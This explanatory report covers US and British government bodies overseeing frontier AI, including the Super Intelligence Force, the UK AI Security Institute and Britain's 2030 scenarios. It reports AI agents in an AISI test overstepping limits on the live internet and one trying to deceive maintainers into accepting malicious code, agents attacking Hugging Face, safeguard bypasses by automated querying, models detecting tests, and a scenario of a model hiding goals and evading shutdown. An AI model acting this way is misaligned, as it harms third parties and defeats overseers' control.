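The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials who already have other jobs. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Trump had promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, a military branch with its own budget and personnel. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of the task force's four leaders.

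| Leader | Main job | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | SEC chairman, chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Solicitor general of Virginia, lawyer in the Senate |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Chief business officer of Uber |
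| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

Clayton had led the intelligence agencies for only two months when he took on this second job, and AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry. The four leaders' posts cover much of what the government needs, including intelligence on rivals, consumer protection, military technology and hiring. But none of them came to government from a career building or testing AI models, so the quality of the Force's report will depend on the staff and advisers they can borrow.

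Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The outside participants include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as the president's informal AI "czar". In 2025, Sacks dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI, and he will probably argue against rules that assume one.

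Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Press accounts of the charter list risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as threats to biosecurity. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or about 12 February if counted from the charter's adoption.

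The earlier date is one day after the companies' deadline for minimum standards and the target for their board meetings. The Pentagon committee's report to Congress is also due on 31 January. The Force will therefore have to draft most of its recommendations before anyone knows whether the accord is working or what the Pentagon has concluded. Michael sits on both bodies and could at least tell each what the other is planning.

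The most important subject in the charter is incident reporting. The Force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. A Reuters account relayed by STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a more modest task, reviewing existing ways of reporting incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first could lead to a new legal duty, while the second might lead only to minor improvements in current procedures.

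Even before the report, the Force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The reporting duty that Trump revoked covered training plans and test results, while the Force is interested in incidents, so the two would overlap only partly. Still, the administration is now considering its own legal reporting duty.

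No published document gives the Force money or legal powers of its own. Trump created it in a social media post. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says the post gave "no indication of what authority or oversight duties" the Force would have. Press accounts of the charter include no budget or staff numbers. Like the Pentagon committee, the Force will have to rely on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can already investigate companies that deceive consumers, and Michael can already influence what the Pentagon demands from its suppliers.

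### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The group takes over the work of an AI task force set up in January 2026. According to National Law Review, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from conflicting, recommends which cases to pursue first and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. It also writes guidance for prosecutors and advises on new laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

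The memorandum mainly concerns people and organisations that misuse AI, such as foreign states, international criminal groups and companies committing fraud. In official language "SI" means all AI, so the group can handle ordinary fraud carried out with a chatbot as well as an attack using a frontier model. Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the Justice Department. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the group.

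Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. This may stop two offices from taking contradictory positions on the same company. The National Law Review warns that it could also slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place to make their case. Companies with political connections in Washington might benefit from that.

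On 3 December, the day of the meeting about the accord, the department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do without approval, which resemble several of the accord's commitments. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance efforts when they decide whether to bring charges and how to settle, so weak controls could count against it later. The guidance therefore gives companies a reason to take their audits seriously. But it creates no new offence, and it matters only once the department suspects somebody has broken the law.

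### Being first as protection

Clayton and Trump argue that leading the world in AI is a safety measure. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He reasoned that falling behind would increase both known and unknown dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that the leading country would be better able to deal with them. When Trump signed the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

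This argument is strong if the main danger is a rival with a decisive weapon. The leading country can examine a dangerous ability before its adversaries have it, and use the time to repair its own systems. The AI Action Plan had justified testing American models on similar grounds. But Buchanan's warning about wasting a lead applies here too, because a lead gives no protection if the country uses all of it to stay ahead.

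The argument is much weaker for accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company, and having better models than China did not prevent the attack. A company at the frontier is also likely to meet new kinds of failure first, with no earlier cases to learn from. And if Chinese leaders accept the same reasoning, both countries have a motive to cut corners, which is the instability Mitre and Predd warned about.

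Kupor has made a more careful case against slowing down. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop other countries from advancing if America paused. This is a reasonable objection to one country pausing alone. It is weaker against an agreement with China, whose president had discussed AI safety measures with Trump in September, and it hardly applies to audits or incident reports, which a company can complete without slowing down much.

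### Self-policing and enforcement

Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and presented it as the industry policing itself. If one of the six companies had no auditor by 1 January, it would be breaking a promise to the president, but no one has shown that it would be breaking a law. Nothing published when Trump announced the Force gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

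Competition makes the lack of enforcement more serious. If thorough controls delay each model by six weeks, a company that keeps its promise loses that time to a rival that does only the minimum, and neither can be sure what the other is doing if the audits stay private. Companies that never signed have promised nothing. A legal duty would impose the same delay on everybody, which may be one reason some industry leaders were asking for federal rules that autumn, although Trump had ruled them out.

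The accord's defenders can reply that it is quick. The companies accepted specific dates about two months after signing, while Congress might have spent a year arguing over definitions. The companies can also change a voluntary standard as soon as it proves useless. The accord may also have some legal effect. The FTC has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it might try the same argument against an AI company that advertised safeguards it did not have. The FTC would probably have to show that the company had misled its customers, which is harder than showing that the company missed a deadline.

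Clayton has compared AI with finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to manage risk. The comparison supports legal powers as well as cooperation, because bank supervisors can inspect a bank's records and order it to change its conduct, and banks cooperate knowing this. Even so, many banks' own models badly underestimated their losses in the 2008 crisis. A similar system for AI without inspectors would leave the regulator without a way to check what companies told it.

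Kupor seems to recognise the problem. He told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. This would make the accord more like regulation. The Force's report will show whether his colleagues agree.

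### What the November elections could change

Voters made AI's unpopularity clear in the midterm elections, Bloomberg reported, and Democrats made gains. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due. Where Democrats chair a committee, they can call Clayton and the companies' executives to testify, and can demand documents, including the audits that the accord lets companies keep private. This may be the elections' quickest effect, because a committee can hold a hearing without the president's signature or the other chamber's consent.

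Passing a law is much harder. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so AI's critics would need many Republican votes. They would have a better chance by adding a provision to a bill the president wants to sign, as Senator Rounds did when he put his committee on AGI into the annual defence bill. Congress could also use the budget to give CAISI more money or attach conditions to any funds the Force requests.

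Incident reporting is the most likely subject for a compromise. The Force's charter raises the possibility of a legal duty to report incidents, and the House's defence bill for 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. A narrow law could require developers to tell the government within a few days when a model escapes its test environment or breaks into an outside system. Officials would then no longer have to rely on companies to volunteer information about attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The law would not let the government decide when a model is too dangerous to release, a power Trump has refused to give it.

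## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It looks for dangerous abilities, often before a model's release, reports its findings to the developer and to ministers, and publishes some of them. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, it cannot make a company hand over a model or postpone a release. Nearly all the models it wants to test belong to American companies, so it also depends on the goodwill of the US government, which restricted foreign access to some of the most capable models in June and September 2026.

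### From task force to institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with serious consequences for jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star.

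His government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. In its first eleven weeks the Taskforce recruited an advisory board that included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to a chronology from the AI Security Institute. By the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team.

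Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, prepared an international summit on AI safety as Sunak's temporary representative. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leading companies agreed to voluntary safety tests, and Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the previous decade's advances in AI "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable".

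By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, less than eight months after the Taskforce started work. A government can evidently build a small testing body quickly if the prime minister takes a personal interest. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers that May, when it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it tested. It had also agreed to share research and test models jointly with the new American institute.

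### What the change to "Security" altered

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the national security agencies and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the announcement in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

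According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, some people who commented on the announcement objected that safety covers much more than security. A biased hiring program can harm thousands of people without threatening national security, and the institute now had less reason to study it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, warning that security weaknesses in frontier models could put military users at risk.

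The change affected the institute's work on highly capable AI much less. A month later, the institute published its approach to loss of control. It still lists alignment, human control of AI systems, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade control among its research areas. It also kept studying some risks that nobody had yet shown to be real, whereas Lutnick told the American institute to concentrate on demonstrable ones.

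### How AISI tests models and advises ministers

Companies give AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements. AISI can often switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. In other tests, AISI leaves the safeguards on and tries to defeat them. In a demonstration for the New York Times, four experts asked an unnamed chatbot for help in making a biological weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it answered.

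AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. The time its testers needed to find a general method of bypassing the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, on the findings of December 2025. In spring 2026, the testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A delay of a few hours may discourage a casual criminal, but a foreign intelligence service has the resources to keep trying for months.

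The December findings also covered biology and chemistry, where models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The laboratory result matters more for security, because it supports Mitre's view that the practical barriers to making a weapon are falling.

Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. AISI also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If they do, a good result may be little evidence of how the model will behave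 after release.

It is unclear how much AISI learns about how companies build their models. AISI says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their general methods without handing over details. Testers who do not know how a model was trained have to guess where to look for problems.

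Ministers use AISI mainly as a source of evidence. In a parliamentary answer of December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but said that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously" (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave AISI the job of building an evidence base on the risks. AISI makes no policy recommendations in its published report on trends, and it shares other findings privately with government agencies and companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Starmer on AI. Under Starmer's successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and in November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about the danger that AI might outpace human control.

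### Budget, pay and research grants

AISI receives £66 million per financial year, about eight times CAISI's allocation, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). The report also gives CAISI's new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $10 million, or $15 million with part of a federal technology loan |
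| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026 |
| Highest ordinary salary | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 in 2025 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The two countries' efforts differ less than these budgets do, because CAISI's budget leaves out classified testing by the NSA and the Department of Energy. But AISI's larger budget is why it can run long experiments and publish so many of them. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion.

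The two salary limits are almost identical, so pay does not explain Britain's advantage in recruitment. Many AISI researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages from companies, and some described the job as a "tour of duty". This approach to recruitment works as long as enough talented people are willing to accept lower pay for a few years.

AISI also pays outside researchers to work on problems that its tests reveal but cannot solve. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. Greenberg reported that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued that progress was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development.

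The programme opened in the summer of 2025 with more than £15 million. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million for universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world. The UK government announced that Amazon's cloud computing business had offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other governments, philanthropists and venture capital investors also took part. By February 2026 the partners had raised the total to £27 million and chosen the first 60 projects. If all the money went to those projects, each would receive £450,000 on average, enough to fund a small team for a few years.

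The programme seeks help from fields that alignment researchers have used relatively little, such as cryptography, complexity theory (the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently) and cognitive science. This is a sensible use of public money, because a company rushing to build its next model has little reason to pay for mathematics that may not help with it. However, the work may take years to produce anything useful, and AISI's own tests suggest that AI capabilities are advancing much faster.

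An earlier, smaller scheme offered grants of up to £200,000 each for research on making society more resilient to AI. Twenty projects won grants in April 2025.

### The simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to trusted partners. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

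AISI's main test was "The Last Ones", a simulation of an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to part of the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over the whole system. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Earlier tests mostly measured single skills, but a long attack also requires the model to remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. A model that had a 95 percent chance of completing each step and could not retry would finish all 32 about one time in five.

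The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving as the model approached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better.

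But the simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which included industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the simulation did not properly test its skill with the industrial ones.

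The AI Security Institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement over the earlier version well. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed three or fewer times in ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more times about as often. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

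AISI then built a harder test, "Zero Energy", which took five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours on its first use, and GPT-6 Astra also solved it. Again, the test had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the successful attempt used only about $50 worth of tokens. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to remain useful for much longer.

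Once a model completes a test, planners know that it has reached a certain level but not how far above that level it is. AISI has the money to build another test, but if each takes five months to build and stays hard enough for only a day, AISI will spend most of its time without a test that can measure the newest models.

### Agents that acted outside their test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI had asked seven models to solve a security challenge, with 122 runs across all models. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

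The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* identified 19 actions in 10 runs that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

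Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected. This rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. AISI also made mistakes in setting up the task, and in some runs the instructions led an agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended limits. But agents also did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

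AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, nor had it specifically told them not to. It could not determine whether they understood they were dealing with real people or thought everything was part of the exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents used an internet connection AISI had given them and did not break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems.

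In December 2025 AISI had seen no harmful spontaneous behaviour and only early signs, under tightly controlled conditions, of abilities linked to autonomy, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The July runs made that finding out of date within eight months. They also showed that government testers can create some of the danger they are trying to measure. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about two weeks before the runs began, but it is unclear how much AISI knew about that attack at the time.

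AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had started three days earlier, but nobody had been watching for it live. AISI has since promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR. These changes are sensible, though the internet limits will make some tests less realistic, since a human attacker could use the whole internet.

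### What dependence on American companies means

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a dispute over a possible way around the models' safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Starmer's government asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

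The US government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month for everyone, not just its allies. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only approved organisations based in the United States could use Mythos 5, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). AISI was nevertheless using Mythos 5 in tests by late July, so the limit evidently did not apply to it in practice, or did not apply for long.

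ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

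Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

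American officials understandably want time to repair their own systems first. But AISI has several times as many testers as CAISI, so keeping them out makes it more likely that everyone will miss a dangerous ability. Britain also runs much of the same software, and loses time it could use for repairs. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of more capable models.

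Narayan, by then a minister attending cabinet, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its policy after he lobbied for the change.

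He did not list all the models, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so access to Gemini alone would not prove that the request had ended. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version, which means that the company was sharing new models again by the autumn.

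When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British emergency plan that assumes early warning from AISI therefore also needs to work without that warning. Getting more from the models already available is a partial remedy. In two government pilots, frontier AI helped find more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, and a central monitoring service has cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight.

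### Voluntary access or legal powers

In February 2024, before Labour came to power, Kyle said that the party would introduce a statutory code making companies "release all of the test data", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. The party became more cautious in office. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software, but leaves out a model that causes damage during testing, before anyone has bought it.

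Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026, saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Companies cooperate partly because AISI gives them expert testing and time to fix what it finds. If a bad result could lead to a ban, they might share fewer models, refuse to switch off their filters, or let lawyers handle every conversation, which would leave AISI with poorer information despite its stronger rights.

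In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee pointed out that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It wanted legal powers to access models and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service.

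Keeping the regulator separate from AISI addresses only part of the objection. AISI's scientists could work with a company without also deciding its punishment, but the regulator would still rely on AISI's technical evidence, and companies would know that. Even so, companies may be less afraid of regulation than ministers suggest. Anthropic told the committee that governments "must set the rules", and OpenAI made a similar argument, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

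The harder problem is that British law has limited force over an American company following its own government's wishes. A law requiring developers to submit any frontier model to AISI before offering it in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI most obviously missed, because Anthropic was not offering it there. If a model were meant for general release, the company would have to choose between the White House's request and the British market. It might release the model later in Britain, leaving British companies without a useful product while AISI waited for access.

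Legal access powers would therefore have done little to prevent the dispute in September. The case for legislation is stronger when AISI has a model and finds something alarming. It can warn the company and the prime minister, but no official can order the company to delay a release, even in Britain. A law could also require companies to report incidents in Britain, including any with unreleased models. Narayan has promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, but not the power to stop a release.

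A statute could also require AISI to report regularly to Parliament and to investigate its own accidents independently. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had received no confirmation until that week. The statute could impose these duties without giving AISI any power to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs.

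## Scenario planning and the AI Cabinet Committee in Britain

AISI can tell ministers what a frontier model did in a test, but others have to work out what such a model would mean for hospitals, tax revenue or benefit payments, and Britain was slower to organise that work. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, published five scenarios for departments to test their plans against. Andy Burnham rearranged responsibility for AI when he became prime minister in July. In late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

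### How officials built the scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office drew up in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published in April 2025. For the first set, the office chose five factors that were both very important for the future of AI and very uncertain. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Because the experts chose for variety, the five scenarios aren't necessarily equally likely, and the office doesn't estimate the likelihood of any of them.

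AISI and the technology department helped with the 2026 version, which has new evidence and entirely rewritten scenarios. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on six factors. The 2026 version added the sixth because the earlier version treated job losses as part of adoption, which confused how widely people use AI with what it does to their work.

| Factor, and what a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
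|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access: many developers compete, and anyone can afford the best models | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: systems act as intended and stay under control | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: AI is everywhere and has a lot of autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
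| Global cooperation: countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scale is relative, so a score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and no scenario covers a complete halt in progress. The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes.

### Five versions of 2030

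In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all software, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Organisations give AI little autonomy, job losses are mostly limited to junior and routine roles, and cyber defenders generally keep up with attackers.

**Open Frontier** has the same low score for capability but much more trouble. Models that anyone can download and modify nearly match the best private ones. This makes AI cheap and reduces dependence on American companies, but users can easily remove the safeguards, and attackers usually stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Because this happens in one of the two least capable scenarios, a department that waited for AGI before preparing for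 loss of control would be too late.

In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still check and direct the work, and unemployment stays stable. Earlier accidents have led Britain's allies to agree on safety standards, although it is hard to confirm that countries comply. The office added this scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

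**Transformation Economy** assumes the same AI capability as Augmented Growth, but workers fare much worse. Two American companies supply most users, firms automate many remote jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels, tax revenue from wages falls, and most of the profits go abroad. The contrast is useful for planners because it shows that even if the Treasury correctly forecast when AI will match human abilities, it still would not know how many people would be out of work.

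**Take-Off** begins in 2029, when automated AI research leads to rapid recursive self-improvement. The leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. One of them acquired unintended goals during training and hides them while running critical systems. The American government gets access to the best models first. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

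Three of the five scenarios include AGI by 2030, by the usual definition. Few governments have given their departments such explicit scenarios to plan with, though the document is "not a statement of policy".

Some details that the office probably intended for 2030 resembled events around the time of publication. It published the scenarios on 15 June, three days after the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much like the rogue systems in Open Frontier but on a smaller scale. The office warns that the real future will contain elements of several scenarios, but a department that used them only for long-term planning would have been unprepared for events within weeks.

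### What departments should do with them

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run an existing policy through all five scenarios to see where it fails. The third exercise adds a sudden shock, such as a major cyberattack, to see whether it disrupts the policy or pushes the country from one scenario towards another. The office also recommends that teams decide what to measure to tell which scenario is approaching.

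Suppose the DWP planned to replace half of its call-centre staff with AI agents by 2030. A stress test might go like this:

| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Agents still need people to step in, so the cuts go too deep |
| Open Frontier | Attacks take the agents offline, and too few staff remain to answer calls |
| Augmented Growth | The plan works if the remaining staff can check the agents' decisions |
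| Transformation Economy | Claims rise sharply, and two foreign companies set the price of handling them |
| Take-Off | The agents may be untrustworthy, and staff no longer understand the work well enough to notice |

In at least four of the five cases, the department would want to keep enough trained people to run essential payments without AI. The office hopes to find actions like this, which make sense in most futures and which officials can take without first agreeing on a forecast. However, keeping the staff would use up some of the savings that were the reason for the plan.

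The office acknowledges some weaknesses in the method. It generally assumes that better AI leads to wider use, although laws, costs or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of many workplaces. It includes little on the quality of jobs, which it leaves to policymakers. The effects of automation on productivity and growth are also uncertain, and the government's Future of Work Unit is analysing them. Using the scenarios is voluntary. The office says departments used the first set widely, but a team can hold a workshop without changing its plans.

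The scenarios have no probabilities, so they are hard to use in the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies ranked by likelihood and impact. The register's 2023 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem such as climate change, and had no separate emergency scenario for highly capable AI. An entry for loss of control would need a likelihood estimate. Capability-based planning avoids this problem by starting from what the government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever the cause.

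### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* that he had promoted Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Most of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. The culture department took over digital transformation and online harms.

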